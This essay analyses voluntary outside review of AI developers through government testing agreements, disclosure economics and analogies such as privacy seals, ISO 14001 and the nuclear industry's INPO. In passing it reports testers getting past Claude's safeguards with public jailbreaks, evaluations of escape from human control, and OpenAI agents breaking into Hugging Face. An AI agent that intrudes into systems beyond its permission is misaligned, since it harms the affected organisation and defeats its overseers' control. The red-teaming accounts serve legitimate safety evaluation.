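A testing agreement involves more review than a seat on an advisory board, because officials examine the company's models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department and then called the AI Safety Institute, made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026, its parent institute, NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Meta was not among the five companies.

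The centre tests models before and after release, mainly for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, but it cannot block a release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some work can happen in classified settings.

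Companies can learn about weaknesses in their models from government testers. In 2024, before Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the American institute and its British counterpart tested the model's safeguards and its biological, cyber and software development abilities. American testers used publicly known jailbreaks and got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic could have hired someone to try those jailbreaks, but it would have found it much harder to hire people with classified knowledge of how governments attack computers or build weapons. Microsoft gives a similar reason for taking part. In News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer says the centre's technical, scientific and national security expertise complements the company's own testing.

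The agreements also give a developer regular contact with the office that handles much of the government's dealings with the industry. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reports that the centre works with companies on voluntary standards. This contact is less of an advantage now that four of a developer's rivals have it. But a leading developer that stayed out would be the only one of the five without it, and officials would probably ask why.

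### How the American arrangements changed

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the centre's name and gave it its present focus on national security. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), he also told it to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Lighter foreign rules would help every American developer, including those that refuse testing.

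On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that set up a separate voluntary system for testing models' hacking abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), security agencies develop classified tests and decide which models are capable enough to be covered. They then ask participating developers for up to 30 days with such a model before its first release to "trusted partners", which are infrastructure companies with early access. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) instead puts the 30 days before the broader release. Under the first reading, developers would have to delay access for even their earliest customers.

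*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials finished the testing framework in August. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported in September that the White House had not published it, so developers could not settle the question by reading the detailed rules. Companies that take part may benefit from seeing rules that others can't. Without the published rules, outsiders cannot judge whether a model has faced a demanding test.

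The centre itself lost influence to the White House. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials told the centre in June to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new order. By October the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported plans to move three of its senior staff to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that in November the centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

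Developers also have more offices to deal with. After AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force. Its tasks include coordinating the government's contact with AI companies, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. A company that spent two years getting to know the centre's staff might now find that other people make the decisions.

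### Agreements with the UK institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) in November 2023. At a summit that month, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not yet given the institute such access. The agreement left each company free to decide when to give access and how much to give.

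The British government then signed more specific memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. None is legally binding. They cover much more than testing. OpenAI's, for example, includes possible uses of its products in public services and investment in British data centres. Google DeepMind's agreement with the institute itself provides for sharing models and data and for joint research, including on how to monitor a model's written reasoning.

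The institute tests for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological abilities, for signs that a model could escape human control, and for weak safeguards. OpenAI has described how the institute's testers worked on its protections against biological misuse, with access to internal information and to versions of its models without the usual refusals. They sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, which it used to improve its filters. This technical help was useful, but OpenAI also hoped to sell services to the British government, so its cooperation does not show how much it valued the testing alone.

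### Whether access weakens oversight

Critics object that these arrangements let companies influence the people who are supposed to watch them. Company representatives can steer officials away from awkward subjects or argue that a strict test is impractical. Consistent with this worry, companies received regulatory relief after White House meetings, and developers' chief executives sat on a board that advised on developers' duties. OpenAI has also urged officials to preserve the American centre's powers and increase its funding. This lobbying could reflect a wish for competent testers or a preference for a familiar centre over security agencies that could delay its releases.

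The usual reply is that review bodies need members who know the industry. Officials who have never run a large cloud service would struggle to judge how Microsoft should have protected its signing keys, and most people with that experience work for technology companies. The Microsoft report supports this reply, because the board that produced it included industry members and still criticized the company severely. But some of those members came from Microsoft's competitors, and the report does not show that they would have been as severe about a fault their own employers shared.

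Reviewers can also use a company's knowledge without letting its executives decide what to examine or conclude. In a testing agreement, the company supplies the model and explains how it works, while government staff assess it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing in research centres that work under long-term government contracts, such as one run by MITRE, which also analyses the airlines' safety data. These contracts restrict the centres' outside work, so the centres do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. The proposal would make each assessment slower and more expensive, but it addresses the objection better than asking executives to declare their interests.

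Hiring from industry raises a related problem, because giving up shares can remove a financial conflict of interest but not political objections to a former employer. In April 2026 the American centre appointed Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as its director, and he gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that he was pushed out after four days, and that White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute.

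Anthropic's experience suggests that testing agreements give companies limited influence. It had worked with the centre since 2024, but that did not stop the Pentagon from designating it a supply chain risk in March 2026, after it refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons.

Political control over reviewers could therefore matter as much as company influence. ABC News reports that critics fear the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and funding. A developer on good terms with the administration might expect gentle treatment and see little risk in joining, while one that had quarrelled with it would have reason to fear a harsh finding, however safe its models were.

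## Reputation as evidence of safety

A company that is careful about safety may get no credit for it, because a careless rival can publish the same assurances. Customers, investors and officials cannot inspect either company's security or read its internal test results, so they have little reason to trust one more than the other. A favourable report from outside reviewers could give them a reason to trust the careful company more. This trust counts towards M, the value of members-only benefits, as long as outsiders know which companies accepted review and believe the reviewers.

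### Why silence can look bad

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that companies would reveal their quality even if no law made them. Suppose five AI developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and each can prove its own score at no cost. Outsiders know the five scores but not which company has which. If every company stays silent, outsiders rate each one at the average, 50.

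Suppose five companies have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and outsiders assume that any company that hasn't proved its score is average among those that haven't. The company with 90 gains by proving its score. The other four then average 40, so the company with 70 gains by proving its score too. The remaining three average 30, so the company with 50 does the same. The company with 30 then proves its score to avoid being grouped with the worst. Only the company with 10 stays silent, and outsiders can infer from this exactly how bad it is. Economists call this process unravelling.

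*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the argument, and several are doubtful for AI developers. If the argument held for AI, refusing a review would look as bad as failing one, and review bodies would have little trouble finding members.

One assumption is that disclosure costs nothing. Suppose that proving a score costs a company the equivalent of 25 points. The two best companies still disclose, but the company that scored 50 would gain only 20 points over the average of the silent group, so it stays silent too, and outsiders can't tell a mediocre company from a dangerous one.

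The argument also assumes that quality is a single score and that each company knows its own. A developer might protect its models well against theft and test them poorly for deception, and it may be unsure how dangerous its newest model is. A company with good results this year may stay silent because outsiders would then expect it to publish next year's results, which could be worse. And disclosure can hurt a whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to discuss long-term harm even if some brands were less harmful than others.

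Most importantly, outsiders have to be suspicious of silence, and often they aren't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player had private information and chose whether to disclose it to another. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many recipients trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. Shoppers made the same error with salad dressing. Many makers of high-fat dressings left the fat content off the label until American law required it, and the fattest dressings then lost sales. If shoppers had already assumed the worst, the new labels would have made little difference.

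People who use AI models get even less feedback than shoppers, since a careless developer can go years without a visible accident. So refusing review probably does a developer little harm while most of its rivals also refuse. It would do more harm if most of them accepted, because customers and journalists would ask the developer why it hadn't.

### A review that a careless company cannot afford

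Membership of a review body is good evidence of safety only if careless companies find it too expensive to join. Suppose outsiders' trust is worth $5 million a year to any member. A careful company has already done the tests and written them up, so review costs it $2 million. A careless company has to delay products, repair faults or risk a bad finding, so a rigorous review costs it $9 million and it doesn't join. A lax review misses most of its faults and costs it only $4 million, so it does join.

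| Review | Company | Value of membership | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | Careful | $5 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| Rigorous | Careless | $5 million | $9 million | −$4 million |
| Lax | Careful | $5 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| Lax | Careless | $5 million | $4 million | $1 million |

Only the careful company joins when review is rigorous, so outsiders can infer that a member is careful. If review is lax, both companies join, and membership is not evidence that a company is careful. Once outsiders notice this, membership no longer brings in the $5 million, and the careful company loses $2 million a year by staying.

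A bigger reward can also attract the careless company. If membership were worth $10 million, the company would spend $9 million to pass even the rigorous review. It would become safer if it spent the money repairing faults, but its membership would mislead people if the money went on paperwork that satisfied the reviewers. A certificate can therefore be useful by attracting companies that are already careful or by making its holders more careful, and evidence that it does one does not show that it does the other.

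Website privacy seals are a real case of lax review. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, relied mainly on websites' own accounts of their practices and charged them up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board included Edelman. SiteAdvisor's software signed up to sites with single-use email addresses to count the resulting junk mail, and installed the sites' downloads to look for spyware. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. One sign-up at a certified site that offered "free" gifts led to 485 emails a week.

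Edelman judged sites by their later behaviour and found that none of the 28 holding TRUSTe's seal in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 holding it in January 2006. He suggests that worthless seals can survive because some users learn slowly and others never learn. TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of his findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both accounts could be accurate, because TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies and did not limit how many emails a site could send.

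A competing seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, but the difference from uncertified sites could be due to chance. When Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the seal was no longer associated with better behaviour. BBBOnLine was also slow to process applications, attracted few sites and later closed the programme to new applicants. The evidence from these seals makes a fairly strong case against lax review but only a weak one for the stricter alternative.

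### What an environmental certificate shows

ISO 14001, an environmental management standard launched by the International Organization for Standardization in 1996, is a much larger programme. Researchers have studied both who joins and what happens afterwards. To earn a certificate, a factory reviews its environmental practices, writes a plan, assigns responsibilities and sets up a way to correct problems. An outside auditor usually checks this management system. The standard sets no limit on pollution, and even a factory with a poor legal record can apply.

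*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) reports that setting up the system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site. A US environmental official told Potoski and Prakash that large sites spend about $1 million. A company could make the same improvements without a certificate, so they argue that the main reason to pay for one is its reputation.

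Other researchers have asked whom companies are trying to impress. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, proposed that certificates reassure business partners who lack information or fear being cheated. Berliner and Prakash, in *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance*, focused on foreign customers and investors. Potoski and Prakash's interviews also point to professional audiences. One of three plant managers thought car buyers might notice the certificate. Another doubted that consumers recognised it but said it impressed suppliers. All nine regulators interviewed knew the programme, and one called it the "gold standard" among similar schemes, though he added that few regulators would give a certified factory an automatic pass.

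Two studies suggest that certification improves behaviour. Potoski and Prakash compared certified and uncertified sites among about 3,700 regulated under the US Clean Air Act. After accounting for each site's legal record and the possibility that better-run sites choose to certify, they concluded that certification reduced the time sites spent in violation of the law. Their second study, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), found that certified sites cut their emissions more than uncertified ones in a sample of more than 3,000.

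The gains are uneven, however. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, found that among American makers of cars, aircraft and other transport equipment, certification reduced on-site toxic releases only at the 10% of factories that released the most. It did not reduce the waste that factories released elsewhere. The heaviest polluters probably had the most to fix. But if heavy polluters can get the certificate, a buyer learns little from it about how clean a factory is, even if the factory has become cleaner.

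Potoski and Prakash think audits discourage deliberate violations while the management system catches accidental ones. If they are right, a review of an AI developer's procedures could make the developer safer, but the review would still be poor evidence that a particular model is safe.

### The Global Network Initiative

In 2005 a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison, relying partly on account information that Yahoo's Chinese operation had given the authorities. Microsoft removed a Chinese journalist's blog at the end of that year, and Google launched a censored Chinese search engine weeks later. Members of Congress questioned all three companies at a hearing in February 2006, and one member proposed a law to restrict how American internet companies dealt with repressive governments.

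The three companies launched the Global Network Initiative in October 2008, together with human rights groups, academics and investors. Member companies promise to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments demand data or censorship. The initiative gave the three companies a way to show that they had changed, and it may have weakened the case for a law.

Each company hires an assessor accredited by the initiative. The assessor reads the company's policies, interviews staff and studies how the company handled a selection of government demands. The initiative's board then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the principles and is improving over time. Companies hold as many seats on the board as all the other groups combined. The public gets a summary, and a company can withhold trade secrets, legally privileged documents and anything the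 law forbids it to reveal.

Even an honest assessor can't vouch for conduct that a company is legally barred from discussing. The board cleared all three founders, including Yahoo, in the first full round, reported in 2014, and every company in the next two rounds. In October 2016, a few months after the second-round report, Reuters reported that Yahoo had secretly searched customers' incoming email for US intelligence agencies in 2015. Yahoo called the article misleading. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had already left the initiative in 2013 because it doubted that companies could speak openly about government surveillance.

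For more than two years no other company joined the founders. Facebook joined in 2013, and seven telecommunications companies, including Vodafone and Orange, followed in 2017. Twitter, which had no comparable scandal in China, stayed out. Dranove and Jin observe that companies with a good reputation may see no need for a certificate, which could explain why the first members were companies with reputations to repair.

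### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, now Meta, created its Oversight Board to review decisions about which posts to remove. The board, whose members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians, started hearing cases in October 2020. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It must also respond publicly to the board's recommendations on wider policy, but it doesn't have to adopt them. Meta put $130 million into a trust to pay for the board and added $150 million in 2022, so it can't withhold a year's funding because it dislikes a ruling.

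The board has used its powers against the company. In 2021 it decided 20 cases, overturned Meta in 14 of them and made 86 recommendations. The board picks difficult cases out of a vast number of appeals, so the 70% overturn rate does not measure how often Meta's decisions are wrong in general. It also reviews no other company, so nobody can use its record to compare Meta with a rival.

Meta also controls much of what the board learns. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal revealed that a programme called cross-check had shielded millions of prominent users from normal enforcement. The board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about the programme, even though it was relevant to the board's May 2021 decision on Donald Trump's suspension. Meta had given the board real authority over single posts but kept control of the decisions that affected far more of them. In January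 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticised it for making the changes hastily.

The board was open to working with other companies, but none submitted decisions to it in its first five years. A rival would have been bound by the rulings of a body that the public associated with Meta, and Meta had already received any credit for setting it up.

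### The White House promises of 2023

Sixteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on their limits. The White House created no system for checking whether the companies kept them.

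*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers scored every company on each question, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores at first and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

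Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy to run the model. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The next lowest average was 34.4%, for encouraging outsiders to report faults. By contrast, every company described what its models could do, which it would want to advertise anyway.

A zero meant that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so they treated silence much as Grossman and Milgrom's outsiders would. This is a little harsh for security measures, which a company may have good reasons not to discuss. But for each security measure, public evidence showed that at least one company had met it, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more without helping thieves. In other areas the scoring was generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety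 organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The scores do not show whether the promises changed what companies did. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0% and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%, but the researchers suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. The public could learn very little from a signature alone, since signatories' scores ranged from 13% to 83%.

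Later assessments used different questions, but their results were no more reassuring. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, published experts' grades for seven developers. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, and none of the seven scored above a D for its plans to keep human-level AI under control. In December 2025 the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores developers on what they disclose, reported an average of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The index had changed its questions and some of the companies it covered, so the fall may overstate how much less open the industry became.

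### When praise follows safety

Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades from 1998, and Dranove and Jin cite a study that found a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. Inspectors could give a bad grade, and customers saw it at the door. A voluntary review body can also fail companies that deserve it, but it can't guarantee that customers see a grade for every developer, because one that expects a bad grade can decline to join. The body can at least prevent members from hiding a bad result after they agree to a review.

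Brundage and colleagues observe that AI developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information, usually under contracts that the public never sees. A developer could then schedule a review for a model it is confident about and keep a worse one out of scope. Transluce's plan to publish the requests that OpenAI refuses is useful because readers will learn some of what the reviewers could not examine.

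A company gets favourable coverage when it announces a review, months before anyone knows the result. If most of the $5 million in the earlier example arrived with the announcement, even a careless company could collect it and then quit, or agree to a review too narrow to find much. Wildeford points out that reputation restrains companies only while governments and the public keep watching. After employees protested in 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and it dropped the promise in early 2025. The reward for a promise is safer to rely on if it depends on later findings, for example because customers ask for the latest report before they renew a contract.

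Even a well-run review rewards companies only for the things it examines. Dranove and Jin describe a study of American nursing homes after the government started publishing some quality measures. The published measures barely improved, and the unpublished ones got worse. A developer under review for biological risks might move staff away from work on deception. Certification can also hurt careful companies that lack it. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show that costly or inaccurate certification can reduce total welfare in a market, partly because it lowers the average quality of uncertified goods and can push good producers out. A small, careful AI developer that could not afford a long review would face the same suspicion as a careless one.

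The gain also depends on how much people already trust the company. In a study of American child care centres that Dranove and Jin cite, accreditation influenced parents less when the centre was long established. A leading developer with a good name may therefore gain little from a favourable review and have more to lose from a bad one. OpenAI was in a different position in November 2026, a few months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its decision to admit outside evaluators resembles what Google, Microsoft and Yahoo did after their troubles in China.

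## One company's accident as a cost to all

When one company causes a disaster, the public may stop trusting other companies that do the same work. Germany has closed all its nuclear reactors, a decision that *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) traces to the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. German operators had nothing to do with the accident but lost their permission to run reactors.

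Companies in an industry share a reputation when the public judges all of them by the conduct of one. Each company then has a reason to care how well its competitors are run, and perhaps to help pay for reviewers to inspect them. But it may still not want to be inspected itself.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five developers has a 2% chance of a serious accident in any year. An accident costs the company that causes it $5 billion and each of the other four $2 billion. Review costs a company $70 million a year and halves its chance of an accident.

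The reviewed company then gains $50 million a year from its own lower risk (1% of $5 billion), and each of the others gains $20 million (1% of $2 billion). A company deciding alone will refuse, because the review costs $70 million and it gains only $50 million. If all five accept, each gains $50 million from its own review and $80 million from the other four, which leaves $60 million after costs. But any of them could then quit, saving $70 million and giving up only $50 million.

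Protection from rivals' accidents is part of G(n), so fear of those accidents can persuade companies to set up a review body, but something else has to keep them in it. In this example, a penalty for leaving worth more than $20 million a year would be enough. American nuclear operators have faced such a penalty for decades.

### Three Mile Island and its aftermath

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, points out that the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had experienced essentially the same failure 18 months earlier. A supervisor there worked out the cause in time to prevent damage, but nobody passed the lesson on to the rest of the industry.

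A presidential commission concluded that obeying the regulations was not enough. It recommended that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979.

Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, told other utility chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, explain why this was believable. Utilities can generate electricity in other ways, so a country that loses faith in nuclear power can close all its reactors. In banking, by contrast, they argue that the belief that the economy can't do without banks limits how much the whole industry suffers for the failures of a few.

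A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also ties nuclear operators together financially. If the damage from an accident exceeds the insurance of the plant that caused it, all of them contribute. Devanney thinks this made them one another's insurers, and that they founded INPO when they realised it.

Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously since then. INPO now has 22 members. According to INPO's own account in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, its budget is about $110 million a year, or $5 million per member on average, and most of it comes from dues based on how many plants and reactors each member has.

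### Inspection by people from other plants

INPO inspects each plant about every two years. Full reviews, with teams of roughly 18 to 25 people, now alternate with smaller visits whose size depends on how well the plant is doing. The inspectors watch control room crews handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, watch refuelling, start-ups and fire drills. They also review maintenance, training, radiation protection and management, and they compare the plant with standards that often go beyond what the law requires.

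Many of the inspectors work for other utilities. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, and about a third of its technical staff are on loan for 18 to 24 months. These people know where plants tend to hide problems, and they take what they learn back to their own utilities. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power* adds that INPO circulates solutions as well as problems, which the government regulator does not.

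Between visits, INPO staff follow each plant's operating data and send its managers a summary twice a quarter. INPO also analyses incidents at all plants. Every member must act on any recommendations INPO issues at its two highest levels of urgency, and inspectors check the results on their next visit.

At the end of a visit, the team meets the utility's chief executive and rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5. The ratings grew out of a 1983 meeting of chief executives. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) defines a 5 as performance that substantially reduces the margin to nuclear safety, and notes that no plant had received one for over a decade. Plants rated 3 or 4 often had managers who set low standards, little self-criticism and widespread equipment problems.

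### What happens to a plant with a bad rating

Members keep the reports confidential, but once a year, in a closed session, INPO's president shows their chief executives every utility's rating by name. One executive, whom Taylor and Wolak quote from Joseph Rees's history of INPO, called this "management by embarrassment". He described the best-rated executives smiling at the praise and the worst-rated ones growing uneasy as the group discussed their problems.

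In 2010, an American commission was considering INPO as a model for offshore oil drilling. Claims Journal reported at the time that attendance at INPO's meeting was mandatory and that executives of poorly performing plants had to explain their plans to their peers. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew how his company's two reactors were doing but was less sure about its coal plants.

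The ratings also affect what members pay for insurance. INPO gives its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the utilities jointly own, which checks the reports for problems that could make a plant uninsurable. INPO can suspend a member, though as of 2007 it had never needed to. It warned that year that suspension would limit a utility's ability to get insurance. Devanney argues that membership is voluntary only in theory, because insurance would be nearly impossible to get for a plant outside INPO.

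INPO usually puts pressure on a utility in stages. Its president may write to the utility's chief executive, then go to the board. The best-known case is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO found that managers were not enforcing standards. A follow-up a year later again found serious problems, which a stern letter and a private meeting did not fix. INPO then formed an industry panel, which harshly criticised the senior managers of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric. The board pushed those managers into early retirement, and their successors carried out INPO's reforms.

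Peach Bottom, which Taylor and Wolak treat as evidence of INPO's power, was also under pressure from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors. The NRC had ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. By the time INPO's panel criticised the managers, the company was already paying for a plant it could not run. The case shows that peers can help remove bad managers, but not that they could do so without pressure from a regulator.

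### The regulator's part

INPO and the NRC have a written agreement to share some data and coordinate their work. The NRC can observe some of INPO's inspections, and INPO must make sure that utilities report any violations they are legally required to report. NRC inspectors stationed at each plant can read INPO's evaluations there. When GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the arrangement in 1991, these inspectors had to read every evaluation but could not take a copy or use it as grounds for regulatory action.

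GAO found no evidence that the NRC was then substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections. It did find that the NRC had done so in 1982, when it cut a programme of special inspections from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work, which NRC staff considered more comprehensive.

The auditors were more worried about the public's access to information. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. One case involved relief valves that workers at three plants had set incorrectly. Operators had INPO's warning, but the public could not read it. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out.

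Camacho reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, considers INPO's inspections far more intrusive than the NRC's and has defended plans for fewer government inspections on the grounds that the industry has a strong safety culture. If utilities cooperate with INPO partly because they fear the NRC, cutting government inspections could weaken INPO's oversight as well as the NRC's.

### How much of the improvement to credit to INPO

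American reactors have improved greatly since the early 1980s, when a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power all year and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91% of its potential output, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had each fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level. At the end of 2024 a similar measure of output was above 93%, though shutdowns had risen in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record years.

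These figures come from INPO, which has an interest in them, but researchers have found the same trend. Taylor and Wolak cite a 1996 study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, which found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell faster after Three Mile Island than before, and fell most at the plants where it had been highest. This pattern might result from a body that embarrasses the worst performers or from a regulator that concentrates on bad plants.

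Taylor and Wolak list several other causes of the improvement. The NRC changed its oversight after the accident, and an industry research institute developed standard safety guidelines. As utilities merged, the number of companies operating reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012, and experienced operators took over more plants. Some states started rewarding utilities for running their reactors more of the time, and wholesale electricity markets later did the same. Operators also learned from experience, and output had been rising since the early 1970s, before INPO existed. Devanney attributes much of the rise in the 1980s to growing demand, because the industry had built more capacity than it needed.

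As with the airlines, researchers have no non-members to compare with members. For her master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, Khan (1998) instead built a computer simulation of how information moves through INPO and the industry, and connected it to an existing model of a nuclear utility. According to Camacho, the MIT results showed that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

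This simulation gives a plausible explanation of how lessons from one plant could improve another. But its results depend on how strong a learning effect the modeller assumes, so it can't measure how much INPO achieved. INPO probably caused a good part of the improvement, given the Peach Bottom case and the NRC staff's respect for its inspections, but nobody has separated its effect from those of other causes.

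Output is also an indirect measure of safety. A well-maintained reactor tends to run more, but an owner can also keep a reactor running when it should be shut down. Davis-Besse had been under INPO's review for more than twenty years when workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten deeply into the lid of its reactor vessel. INPO later called this a defining moment for the industry and blamed the plant's safety culture.

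### Cost, secrecy and control by the industry

Devanney accepts that INPO raised standards, but he considers it bloated and obsessed with paperwork. He estimates that a plant's dues roughly equal its liability insurance premium. His main complaint is that INPO has no reason to weigh cost against safety, because a severe accident could lead to enormous claims against the whole industry. He would let competing inspection companies work for insurers instead.

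INPO's defenders reply that its work saves money. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so preventing 11 shutdowns a year across the country would save enough to cover INPO's whole budget. That seems achievable for an industry whose typical plant once had six a year, although the remaining shutdowns may be harder to prevent. Fear of a rival's accident is therefore only part of the reason to belong, since a utility also gains directly when its own reactors run more.

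Secrecy is harder to defend, but INPO told GAO that publication would make utilities defensive and less candid, and that they would aim to satisfy the rules and avoid criticism rather than aim higher. INPO's early history supports this. It at first sent its evaluation reports to the whole industry, and Rees found that their writers softened the wording because chief executives were nervous about who might read them. INPO then restricted each report to the plant's owner, and a later INPO chief executive said discussions became more open.

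But shared reputation also gives companies a selfish reason for secrecy. If a bad report about one plant makes the public distrust them all, every member benefits from hiding it. Residents who live near a plant rated 4 cannot learn its rating from INPO, and outsiders cannot check whether INPO's ratings are too generous.

Industry control raises similar doubts. INPO's founders considered a board of outsiders but decided that utilities would not accept its authority. Utility chief executives therefore fill the board, and people from outside the industry sit on an advisory council. Devanney thinks the largest utilities are in charge and have little interest in helping new competitors. One advantage of the arrangement is that a chief executive can hardly dismiss criticism from people who also run reactors.

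Taylor and Wolak worry more about changes in how utilities make money. A utility gained little by running a reactor that needed repair when states set electricity prices, but it can gain a lot in wholesale markets. Prices in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in summer 2011, while a reactor costs about $15 per megawatt-hour to run, so a 1,000-megawatt reactor could earn almost $3 million in an hour. An owner might then postpone a shutdown that it would otherwise have accepted, despite peer pressure from INPO.

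New companies may not feel the pressure. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a US government programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's supplier programme by April 2026. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to a system designed around large reactors. These companies could suffer badly from an accident at another company's plant, but they have no operating reactors yet and have not seen the savings that persuade older utilities to stay.

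### The international version

After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators extended the idea to other countries by forming the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*. WANO sends international teams to inspect members' plants and circulates reports of incidents. INPO runs the Atlanta centre, one of WANO's four regional centres. Its members include utilities in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa, China and the United Arab Emirates.

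WANO has the same motive as INPO but weaker means of enforcement. Its members work under different governments and don't share one insurer. Utilities outside the United States follow INPO's policy on struggling plants only because they choose to. Tokyo Electric Power, which owned the Fukushima plant, was a WANO member when a tsunami flooded its reactors in 2011. WANO then made its reviews more frequent and gave more attention to plant design and severe accidents, so its earlier reviews had evidently left out some of the most important issues.

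### The chemical industry after Bhopal

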